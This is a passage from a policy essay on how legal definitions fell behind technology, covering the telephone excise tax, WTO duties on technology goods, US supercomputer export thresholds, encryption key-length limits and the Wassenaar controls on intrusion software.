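The definition of local service has fit later services much better. It covers access to a local telephone system and "any facility or service" that goes with it, and does not refer to price. Allegra (2007) held in *Comcation, Inc. v. United States*, a Court of Federal Claims case, that it covered services an internet provider had bought between 1998 and 2002. Congress wrote both definitions in the same law, but based this one on what the customer gets and the other on how the company charges.

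Maguire and Mast (2007), in *The Telephone Excise Tax*, a report for Congress, expected refunds of about $13 billion, roughly $8 billion for individuals and $5 billion for businesses. The tax on local and long-distance service together had raised $5.9 billion in 2005. The IRS expected as many as 181 million claims, according to GAO's *Telephone Excise Tax Refund Requests Are Fewer Than Projected* (2007), an audit for the Senate. The IRS offered individuals a standard refund of $30 to $60, depending on household size, so that they would not have to search through old phone bills.

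*About $4 billion in IRS phone tax refunds still unclaimed* (Abrams, 2007) reported that about half of the individuals' money was still unclaimed in October 2007. Businesses claimed a much smaller share of their money. They could not use the standard amount and had to work from their bills or from a formula. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Telephone Excise Tax Refund Program Was Successfully Implemented for Businesses* (2008) found that 5.6 per cent of the businesses that had filed returns had made a claim, for a total of $876.6 million. By the end of 2007, the government had paid back or promised something like $5 billion of the $13 billion it had no right to collect.

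### Old product descriptions in customs law

Customs officers face this problem every day, because the duty on a product depends on which description it fits. In 1996 a group of governments promised to abolish duties on a list of high-tech goods under the Information Technology Agreement, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement. The negotiators listed most of the goods by their codes in the international system for classifying traded goods, but wrote descriptions for some products that had no settled code.

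Over the following decade, manufacturers combined products that the negotiators had thought of as separate. The European Union began charging duties of 6 to 14 per cent on three of these combined products, arguing that added functions had turned some of them into consumer goods that the agreement did not cover, according to AJOT's *EU loses in WTO information technology row*. The United States, Japan and Taiwan complained to the WTO. US officials estimated world trade in the three products at $44 billion in 2009, according to International Business Times' *WTO raps EU tariffs on technology goods*.

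The flat screens were computer monitors. The 1996 description covered flat panel displays for use with products in the agreement, such as computers. When a monitor could also take a signal from another source, such as a DVD player, the EU often taxed it as video equipment. The WTO panel held that a screen designed for use with a computer fitted the description even if it could also be connected to other devices.

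Set-top boxes raised a harder question, because the negotiators had described them in more detail. The agreement covered boxes with a microprocessor and a modem for reaching the internet. The EU denied duty-free entry to boxes that could also record programmes on a hard disk. It also excluded boxes that reached the internet through newer connections such as Ethernet or wireless, because it did not count these as modems. The panel rejected both exclusions, finding that adding a recorder did not remove a box's communication function and that the EU had defined "modem" too narrowly.

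The third product was an office machine that prints, scans, copies and sometimes faxes. In 1996, computer printers were duty-free but photocopiers were not. The EU had in effect treated any machine that could copy 12 or more pages a minute as a photocopier. The panel instead looked at how the machines worked. The photocopiers described in the 1996 text project an image of the page onto a light-sensitive surface. The new machines scan the page into digital data and print that data, so the panel did not regard them as photocopiers, however fast they were.

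In each case the panel started from the ordinary meaning of the words and asked whether the new machine, with its actual features, came within them. It did not ask whether the product had existed in 1996 or assume that every successor to a duty-free product was duty-free. The European Commission, which had wanted to renegotiate the whole agreement, was right to stress that the ruling set no general principles (AJOT, *WTO raps EU in IT suit, Brussels complains*).

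The WTO's members adopted the panel's report on 21 September 2010, and the EU said in October that it would comply, according to the European Commission. But a panel can only interpret the existing list, so products that no description fitted, such as satellite-navigation devices, stayed outside the 1996 agreement. The agreement provided for regular reviews of its coverage in light of new technology, but any change needed consensus, and talks in the late 1990s failed. More than 50 WTO members finally agreed in December 2015 on an expansion, which added 201 products.

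### How long the mismatches lasted

The starting dates below are partly judgment calls. For phones and computers on the tax list, the period is an upper limit, because listing them made sense at first.

| Definition | Out of date from | Repair | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-free screens, set-top boxes and office machines | about 2005, with the EU's duties | WTO panel, 2010 | about 5 |
| Toll call | 1997, when AT&T dropped distance | Appeals courts and the IRS, 2006 | 9 |
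| List of duty-free technology goods | soon after 1996 | New agreement, 2015 | up to 19 |
| Mobile phones as listed property | at some point after 1990 | Congress, 2010 | up to 20 |
| Computers as listed property | at some point after 1984 | Congress, from 2018 | up to 34 |
| Renting a computer for research | about 2006, with cloud computing | None by mid-2026 | about 20 so far |

Judges and panels acted faster than legislators and negotiators because they had to decide the case in front of them. The people who brought these cases had a lot of money at stake and an argument from the text. A laptop owner in 2010 had only a few dollars and some tedious record-keeping at stake, and had no argument from the text because a laptop was plainly a computer. When a definition is clear but covers too much, usually only the body that wrote it can narrow it, and that body may have little reason to hurry.

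Courts acted quickly but could not write a better definition. Rogers and Sutton agreed that the 1965 Congress had wanted to tax ordinary long-distance calls, yet nearly all of them became tax-free. Congress could have restored the broad 1958 wording in a sentence. But it had voted in 2000 to repeal the tax, in a package that the president vetoed, and after 2006 the bills before it would have repealed what was left.

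## Supercomputers in export law: how the speed threshold moved

The United States requires exporters to get a government licence before they sell certain goods abroad, including many with ordinary civilian uses. For computers, the government has mainly based this requirement on calculating speed, so exporters needed a licence to sell machines faster than a set threshold to certain countries. This is the closest precedent for AI laws that count training compute, since both use a measure of computation as a proxy for what somebody might do with it. However, speed is a rate and training compute is a total, so a slow computer can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

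### Why the government controlled computers by speed

Military scientists used the fastest computers to simulate nuclear explosions, design missiles, break codes and search satellite images for targets. Others used the same machines to forecast the weather or design cars. An official cannot tell from an order form what the buyer will calculate, and the buyer may lie about it.

Speed was a workable proxy because the hardest military problems needed very fast computers and exporters could calculate a computer's speed from the manufacturer's specifications before shipping it. Under the official method, exporters had to assume that parts of a computer could run simultaneously if the maker claimed so "in a manual or brochure".

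The Commerce Department ran the controls through its Bureau of Export Administration, which it renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002. The bureau's control list gives every controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and digital computers come under ECCN 4A003. The speed threshold varied with the destination and sometimes with the buyer, so a machine that could be exported to a close ally without a licence might need one for China.

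### Counting theoretical operations

Until 2006, the speed threshold used composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) explains how to calculate CTP in three steps.

The exporter first finds how fast each processor does arithmetic. For numbers with a fractional part, this is the rate of addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. Additions of whole numbers count for a third as much.

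The next step adjusts for word length, which is how many binary digits (bits) the processor uses for each number. Longer words give more precise results. The formula is

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

where R is the rate from the first step, WL is the word length and TP is the processor's theoretical performance. A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds of one.

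Finally, the exporter combines the processors, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + ... + Cn × TPn

The coefficients C are below 1 because processors working together spend time waiting for each other. When each processor has its own memory, the coefficient falls as the machine grows, and it falls further if the links between processors carry less than 20 megabytes a second.

A hypothetical machine has 1,024 ordinary processors, each with its own memory and fast links to the others. The processors each complete one billion 64-bit operations a second, so each has a theoretical performance of 1,000 MTOPS.

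| Processors | Coefficient | Contribution (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 | 23,250 |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 | 19,200 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 | 86,400 |
| 257 to 1,024 | 0.30 | 230,400 |
| Whole machine | | 360,250 |

Simple addition would have given 1,024,000 MTOPS, so the formula credits the machine with about a third of its peak speed.

If the owner connected the same processors through an ordinary office network instead, the law would treat them as 1,024 small computers of 1,000 MTOPS each, not as one machine of 360,250 MTOPS. Under the method, exporters were not supposed to add up computers joined by a local network. This was sensible for an office full of desktop computers in 1994, but it became a problem once people learned to make such networks do a supercomputer's work.

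### Agreeing on a number

Under export rules at the start of the 1990s, a supercomputer was any computer rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete, because ordinary computers were improving along with the fastest ones. It favored some form of indexing, which would have made the definition relative. The appendix was not part of the main panel's findings, and the government kept fixed thresholds.

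In February 1994 the bureau raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 MTOPS. It had agreed the figure with Japan, its partner in controlling supercomputers, and was still pressing for 2,000. The same rule let exporters ship computers of up to 260 MTOPS to most destinations without an individual licence, after a change by COCOM, the group of Western governments that coordinated export controls during the Cold War. A 400 MTOPS computer was therefore not a supercomputer, but it still needed a licence to be exported to China.

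The rule took effect on the day the bureau published it. Export rules are exempt from the usual comment period and waiting time because they involve military and foreign affairs. At this stage, the speed of an update depended mostly on how quickly other governments agreed.

### What could still be controlled

President Clinton decided in 1993 to review the computer controls periodically, which required a way to choose the speed threshold. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), began with the "basic premises" that must hold for any such control to make sense. Some important military problems must require very fast computers, so that anyone without such computers gets no solution or a much worse one. Some countries that worry the United States must have the scientists and the military organisation to pursue those problems. And fast computers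 must have features that make it possible to control them.

Under these premises, the threshold has to be above the speed of machines whose spread nobody can control any longer, since restricting them imposes costs without keeping them from anyone. It also has to be below the speed that the military problems require, or the rule will let through machines that can solve them.

According to GAO (1998), a review by Congress's auditors, the study found military uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 and above. It concluded that trying to control the spread of computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost government and industry too much, become increasingly ineffective, and damage the credibility of export controls in general.

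The bottom of the range rises largely because of the price, size and number of computers sold. A small machine that dealers sell by the thousand is much harder to keep track of than a room-sized one that only its manufacturer can repair. As the market improves, more powerful computers become small and widely sold, while an old military calculation needs no more speed than it did before. The bottom of the range therefore rises past the speed needed for one military use after another.

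The government stopped controlling the newly exempt computers because control no longer worked. A 7,000 MTOPS computer was still as useful for designing weapons in 2002 as it had been in 1995. Foam drones are exempt from licensing for a different reason, which is that they are harmless.

According to a Georgia Tech page on the study, *Building on the Basics* (1995) provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995 and for a renegotiated agreement with Japan. From January 1996, new rules sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies were in Tier 1, and countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism were in Tier 4. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia and India, the threshold was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones.

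Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question in 1998 with Patrick Homer. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* examined whether the premises still held and what range of thresholds could satisfy them. According to the Commerce Department, which released it, the study found that the technology was developing "at an astounding rate".

### Congress fixes 2,000 MTOPS

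Congress was less willing to let the executive set the threshold. In November 1997 it wrote a limit of 2,000 MTOPS into the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998. Section 1211 (U.S. Code, *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*) required exporters to notify the government ten days before exporting any digital computer above that level to a listed country. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department, or the government's arms control agency, objected in writing, the export needed a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998) applied this rule to computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS going to Tier 3 countries.

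To change the level, the president had to send Congress a report and then wait 180 days. The report had to assess whether foreign suppliers offered computers at the new level, what military uses those computers could have, and how those uses would affect American security. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days, not counting any days after either house has adjourned for the session.

The administration disliked the law. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that Samuel Berger, the president's national security adviser, predicted a "bureaucratic logjam". It counters that the administration's own official in charge of export controls, William Reinsch of the Commerce Department, had told Congress that American companies were selling about two such computers a week. Reinsch's own complaint has held up better than Berger's. The law also required officials to check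 every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, and Reinsch pointed out that this duty would continue "in perpetuity". With a fixed threshold and a growing market, the number of checks would have risen from two a week to thousands.

By July 1999 the president was asking to raise the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS, arguing that computers up to that speed were so widely on sale that no one could control them (Federal Register, 1999). Because of the 180-day wait, the new level could not apply to advance notices until January 2000.

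Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a consumer desktop computer, during that wait. The faster models exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so for a few months Apple had to notify the government before selling one to a customer in China or Russia. Apple made a television advertisement about the restriction, in which tanks guarded the computer. Much of the G4's rated speed came from a unit that handled several 32-bit numbers at once, which is useful for graphics and sound but less so for simulating a bomb. Under CTP, each of those operations still counted at two-thirds of full credit.

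Japan's export rules had a similarly unexpected effect in 2000, when the trade ministry required approval for exports of Sony's PlayStation 2 because officials thought somebody might use the games console's graphics hardware to guide missiles. In both countries, a rule written with laboratories and armies in mind had come to cover a consumer product without any change to its text.

The threshold then rose quickly. The president announced a level of 28,000 MTOPS for Tier 3 in August 2000, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added it to the regulations that October, along with a level of 45,000 for the lower-risk countries of Tier 2. The threshold for advance notice rose to 85,000 in March 2001. A year later the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised the Tier 3 threshold to 190,000, 95 times the number Congress chose in 1997.

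### The auditors and the clusters

The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress. It reviewed these increases one after another and was rarely satisfied.

GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a report of September 1998, found that American manufacturers could name no sales lost to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries. Russia, China and India had built their own fast computers, but these had limited capability. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

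This is good evidence against the claim that the controls were sending business to foreign firms. It is weaker evidence against Goodman and colleagues, who argued mainly that policing the spread of such machines cost too much. If American firms sell a computer in large numbers through dealers worldwide, the government may lose track of the machines even if no foreign manufacturer is involved.

The dispute was partly about undefined terms. The administration kept calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but in February 2000 GAO replied that it could not assess the justification for the 1999 levels because nobody had clearly defined either term in law or regulation. The government had only loose criteria for changing its otherwise precise definition of a fast computer.

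GAO (1999) also objected that the president's July 1999 report left some of the statute's questions unanswered. Presidents' reports dealt mainly with whether other countries could get the computers and less with what their armed forces would do with them. The administration believed control was impossible, so it may have seen no point in asking about military use. GAO argued that if the United States could not keep computing power from a potential enemy, it needed to know what that enemy could now do in order to prepare. It recommended that the government study which countermeasures it might need and that a panel of experts look for better ways to control computing, but the government did neither.

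That review went further than the earlier ones and concluded that the system could not prevent countries of concern from obtaining high-performance computing. A large part of the reason was clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share a calculation over a network. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts both clusters and single machines as high-performance computers. The CTP method did not count clusters as such if an ordinary network connected them. A foreign laboratory could therefore legally import a few hundred computers and assemble them into a machine that no American exporter could have sold it whole.

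Both sides used clusters in the argument over 190,000 MTOPS. According to IT World Canada, the Bush administration cited clusters as evidence that controls on single machines achieved little. It also predicted that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign companies would sell them if American ones could not. GAO's auditors judged that the threshold increases "were not adequately justified". GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again criticized the president's report for focusing on availability.

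The administration probably had the better case on the threshold, because blocking the sale of one large machine does little good when the buyer can link many small ones. But a cluster works best when a calculation splits into pieces that rarely need to exchange results, and some simulations do not split that way. It was therefore reasonable to keep controlling the kinds of machine that a cluster could not replace, provided that the formula could identify them. The auditors had the better case on procedure, because the reports did not fully cover the military uses that the 1997 law required them to address.

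### Weighted teraflops

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that composite theoretical performance (CTP) treated machines full of cheap, widely available microprocessors as equal to vector computers, which mattered much more for national security. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. CTP also gave credit for short-word operations, which by then were a standard feature of inexpensive chips, and this overstated a computer's power for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

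People had been proposing replacements since 1999. One idea was simply to count processors. Others added the speed of the memory or of the connections between processors, which would have been closer to how computers perform on real problems. Officials rejected them all, because they raised new problems of definition or required manufacturers to disclose more confidential data. What they chose was simpler than CTP. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is

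APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + ... + Wn × Rn

where R is each processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, and W is a weight. Only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits count. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT).

The weights roughly reflect how the two types compared over a range of applications. To prevent disputes over the category, the rule specifies how many registers (small stores inside the processor) a vector processor has and how many numbers each must hold.

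A second invented machine has vector processors with the same peak speed as the first. The licence columns show whether each machine would need a licence under the threshold of 190,000 MTOPS and under its replacement, 0.75 WT.

| 1,024 processors | CTP (MTOPS) | Licence before? | APP (WT) | Licence after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in one machine | 360,250 | Yes | 0.31 | No |
| Vector, in one machine | 360,250 | Yes | 0.92 | Yes |
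| Ordinary, on an office network | 1,000 each | No | 0.0003 each | No |

The two large machines had the same score under the old formula. The new formula removed controls on the ordinary machine, which a foreign buyer could more or less build from parts, but kept them on the vector machine. Officials now used processor design as a second proxy, alongside speed. They still did not count networked computers together, but they now acknowledged that the rule could not stop clusters. When they chose 0.75 WT, they took account of Chinese clusters that already ranked among the 500 fastest computers in the world.

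The change came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 governments at the time that had taken over coordinating export controls after COCOM ended. Its members agreed on the formula and the threshold in December 2005. The president reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the report did not fully address what the 1997 law required.

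The change affected very little trade. The bureau expected the new threshold to cut licence applications for these computers by about 90 per cent, or six applications, over six months. The system of formulas, tiers and reports to Congress was therefore handling about seven applications every half-year.

### The thresholds in order

The early thresholds below defined a supercomputer or set a general level for licences. Those from 1996 to 2002 applied to Tier 3 countries, and those in weighted teraflops apply to most destinations.

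| In force | Threshold | What it decided | Who changed it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until February 1994 | 195 MTOPS | What counted as a supercomputer | (starting point) |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | What counted as a supercomputer | Commerce rule, after agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 260 MTOPS | Individual licences for most destinations | Commerce rule, after a COCOM decision |
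| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS military, 7,000 civilian | Licences for Tier 3 | President, using the 1995 study |
| From the 1997 act | 2,000 MTOPS | Advance notice for Tier 3 | Congress, by statute |
| January 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | Advance notice and military buyers, Tier 3 | President, report and 180-day wait |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Licences for Tier 3 | President, effective at once |
| March 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Advance notice for Tier 3 | President, report and 60-day wait |
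| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Licences for Tier 3 | President, after a report to Congress |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Licences under ECCN 4A003 | Wassenaar, report to Congress, Commerce rule |
| 2011 to early 2023 | in steps, including 3 WT, up to 29 WT | The same | The same route each time |
| March 2023 | 70 WT | The same | The same route |

The threshold rose 95-fold in about four years, from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling every seven or eight months. The later rise from 0.75 to 70 WT was almost as large, at 93-fold, but took 17 years, with a doubling about every 31 months. The first rise was faster partly because the 1997 threshold was already out of date when Congress chose it, so presidents were catching up. The better formula probably also slowed the later rise. It gave ordinary processors a low weight and ignored the short-word operations that chip makers kept adding, so mass-market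 machines took longer to reach the limit.

The route also got slower. Wassenaar governments agreed on an increase in December 2009, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Implementation took six months after the December 2015 meeting, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) carried out the 2016 decisions in August 2017 but delayed the change for computers until late September.

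The latest step in the table, from 29 to 70 WT, took 15 months. By 2021, large database servers for banks, hospitals and fraud detection were approaching the 29 WT limit, and a new generation of processors would have pushed them over it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), governments chose 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth" before the next adjustment. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the new threshold only kept pace with the market.

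Officials left some thresholds unchanged as computers got faster. The control on sales to countries that the United States accuses of supporting terrorism was 6 MTOPS in early 1994 and still 6 in 2006, by which time it covered practically every computer on sale. When the bureau converted it to the new unit, it based the figure on the Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s, and set the threshold at 0.00001 WT. Officials may have wanted such a low threshold for an embargo. But the bureau admitted to an oversight in another rule. Under a 1996 provision, sales of some computers of up to 500 MTOPS to sensitive buyers in the same countries were exempt from a report to Congress. From 1998 no computer that slow was on the national security list, so the exemption applied to nothing, and officials raised the main threshold several times before anyone noticed.

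The 1997 act also remains in force, and it still refers to composite theoretical performance, which the bureau removed from the computer entries in 2006. The executive has treated weighted teraflops as the successor and still reports each change to Congress, a task now assigned to the Commerce Secretary. The 70 WT threshold also fails to measure the performance that matters most for AI, since chips for training models mostly calculate with numbers shorter than 64 bits, and APP ignores those calculations. In October 2023 the bureau added a paragraph to ECCN 4A003 for computers that meet a separate performance test written for AI chips, as the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

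## Encryption and intrusion software in export law

The rules on fast computers covered machines, whose speed an exporter can work out from the specifications. Governments have also tried to control programs directly, which meant defining the kind of program they wanted to control. The United States set a numerical limit for encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and then loosened that limit over decades. In 2013, 41 governments agreed on a written description of hacking tools, which they began rewriting three years later.

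### A limit of 40 bits

An encryption key is a string of bits, and the simplest way to break a cipher is to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

Until 1996, American law treated most encryption products as weapons. The State Department kept them on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, and exporters needed its approval. The main aim was to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages. Key length was a natural proxy for how hard an encrypted message would be to read, since it largely determines how much work it takes to break the encryption.

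In 1992 the US government and the software industry agreed that mass-market programs would get quick export approval if they used either of two approved ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. Lotus used 64-bit keys in the foreign edition of its Notes program but complied by sending 24 of the bits with each message in a form that only the National Security Agency could read, which left the agency 40 bits to search.

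### Why key length failed

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one Netscape session encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a test message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 computers.

By then the government had begun to raise the limit. In late 1996 President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the keys. The government's own Data Encryption Standard also used 56-bit keys. At Goldberg's pace, a 56-bit search would have taken about 26 years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties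 group, completed one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time at the pace of the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 56 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 20 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3 × 10^19 years |

No key length in this table suits the purpose of the control. If a charity can read a 56-bit message, so can a criminal gang, and even the National Security Agency cannot break a 128-bit key. If a length existed that only the agency could break, others could break it within a few years at most. Sellers can also lengthen a key at almost no cost. A programmer could cross the key-length threshold by changing a few lines of code, whereas a computer maker had to build a faster machine to cross the speed threshold.

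Foreign products also weakened the limit. In 1999 a survey led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In his 1996 order, Clinton had declared that competing foreign products were no reason to lift the control, although his administration argued the opposite about computers.

The internet caused a third problem. The export rules treated posting a program on a website that foreigners could reach as exporting it, even though the person posting it had no particular destination in mind. Online shops also needed strong encryption to take card payments from customers abroad. The Commerce Department responded one industry at a time, so the permitted key length came to depend on who was buying. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), issued that September, allowed banks in specified countries to receive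 products of any key length. The bureau's *Encryption Items* of that December loosened the rules for insurers, health-care users, online merchants and foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

### Source code as speech

Two academics meanwhile challenged the idea that a program was only a product. One was Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who had written an encryption method called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials classed it as a munition. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that requiring a licence to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that people had to get the government's permission before they spoke.

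A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, reasoning that cryptographers exchange ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the court could do so.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but would need a licence to export the same code electronically. A district judge ruled for the government in 1998, because he thought source code was mostly functional and only occasionally expressed ideas. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment does protect source code, but that courts must also weigh what the code can do, so the government may regulate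 it if its interest is strong enough. The court sent the case back for the judge to consider the new export rules.

The exception for print was awkward because a book could carry the same code as a disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed books containing the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, and rebuilt the program from the pages. A rule based on what code does has to treat the book and the disk alike, and a rule based on speech has trouble distinguishing them too. Neither case ended in a final judgment against the controls, so the common account that Bernstein's lawsuit ended them is too simple. The lawsuits probably pushed the government toward changes that software companies were already demanding.

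### From key length to "retail"

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies sell encryption "of any key length" to non-government buyers outside the embargoed countries once officials had reviewed the product. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product counted as "retail".

A retail product had to be generally available to the public. A company could show this if independent shops sold it, if it was designed for individual consumers, or if it sold in large volume by mail order, by telephone or online. The product also had to meet four conditions:

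- Users could not easily change the encryption.
- It needed no substantial support from the supplier (calls to a help desk did not count).
- The maker had not customised the encryption for the buyer.
- It was not network equipment for large volumes of traffic, such as a high-end router.

Officials now asked how a product was sold rather than how hard it was to break. This was closer to what they could control, because products sold in large numbers, like small computers, were hard to track. But a company could not answer the question from a single figure on a specification sheet. It had to ask the bureau, although it could normally start selling to non-government buyers 30 days after filing a complete request. Key length now mattered so little that a company could lengthen the key of an approved product by sending a letter certifying that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

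The rule also gave Bernstein and Junger most of what they had wanted. Anyone could post encryption source code that was free of licence fees after sending the bureau the web address or a copy, which the bureau expected to take five minutes.

In October 2000 the bureau exempted exports to the European Union and eight other countries from the 30-day wait and from the distinction between government and other buyers. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) extended the simpler mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits, the previous limit.

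By this time ordinary goods such as cars and toys were beginning to encrypt data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identifying Encryption Items* describes a note that the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on in December 2009. The note took many products out of the encryption category if they used cryptography only to support some other main purpose. Computers, communications equipment and security products stayed in the category.

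Later guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security still uses a key-length threshold of 56 bits alongside the test of primary function. One of its examples is a car whose only encryption above 56 bits is in a built-in mobile phone of a mass-market type. The encryption controls do not cover the car, because they would not cover the phone by itself. Since nearly every modern product uses keys of at least 128 bits, the threshold excludes very little, and whether the controls apply depends mostly on a product's purpose and how it is sold.

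### How the Wassenaar lists change

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It was set up in July 1996 and now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and nearly all European Union countries. An Experts Group works on the lists of controlled items, and all members make the decisions at a plenary meeting, usually each December, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Every change needs consensus. A change has no legal force in a member country until that country changes its own rules, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*.

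An annual review lets members of the Wassenaar Arrangement correct small problems before they grow. In December 2025, they revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The pandemic prevented any plenary between 2019 and 2022, though members still agreed on some changes in 2021, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Even with that gap, the review process is much faster than that of the agreement on duty-free technology goods, whose members took 19 years to expand their list.

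### A description of spyware

In 2013 France and Britain proposed new controls because campaigners had shown that repressive governments were using commercial spyware against dissidents and reporters (Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) gives the background). One target was FinFisher, which, according to Just Security, its makers marketed to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware through flaws in the software update process. IFEX reports that the British proposal referred to "offensive cyber tools". The text the members adopted that December used "intrusion software" instead.

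Intrusion software had to meet two conditions. First, it had to be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the system. Second, it had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal sequence of steps so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The definition excluded debuggers, copy-protection software and tools for tracking lost devices.

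According to briefing slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement, its members controlled equipment and programs built for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for "communication with" it, and the technology needed to develop it. They did not control intrusion software itself. Such a control could have applied to anyone who carried an infected phone across a border. "Technology" in export law means technical information, so the control on technology could cover an explanation of how an attack works.

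Access Now, a digital-rights group, thought critics overestimated the control's reach because many of them read the definition without the separate list of controlled items. The drafters clearly meant to control FinFisher and its competitors, but the definition described how such tools work, and defenders' tools often work the same way. In penetration testing, for example, a security company breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find weak points. The testers use software that evades antivirus programs and makes computers run outside instructions.

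### The American proposal of 2015

In 2015 the United States published a draft rule to implement the 2013 text, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register. The draft required a licence to export the listed items to any destination except Canada. It confirmed that the new entries included penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would presume against a licence for any item with zero-day capability, meaning that it could exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, a company could need a licence to discuss a flaw with its own foreign engineer.

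The bureau conceded that it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments. Many objected that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licences would burden people who protect networks, and that the control on technology could cripple research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain the attack to the company before it can fix the flaw, and under the rule that explanation might need a licence.

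Some of the trouble came from American choices, such as the lack of exceptions, but the shared text also caused problems. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of Japan's version of the control. A separate entry from the same 2013 decision, on systems that monitor traffic across internet networks, received far fewer comments. It covered only products that performed every function on a list, so it excluded ordinary network tools that performed only some of them.

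### Narrowing the phrase

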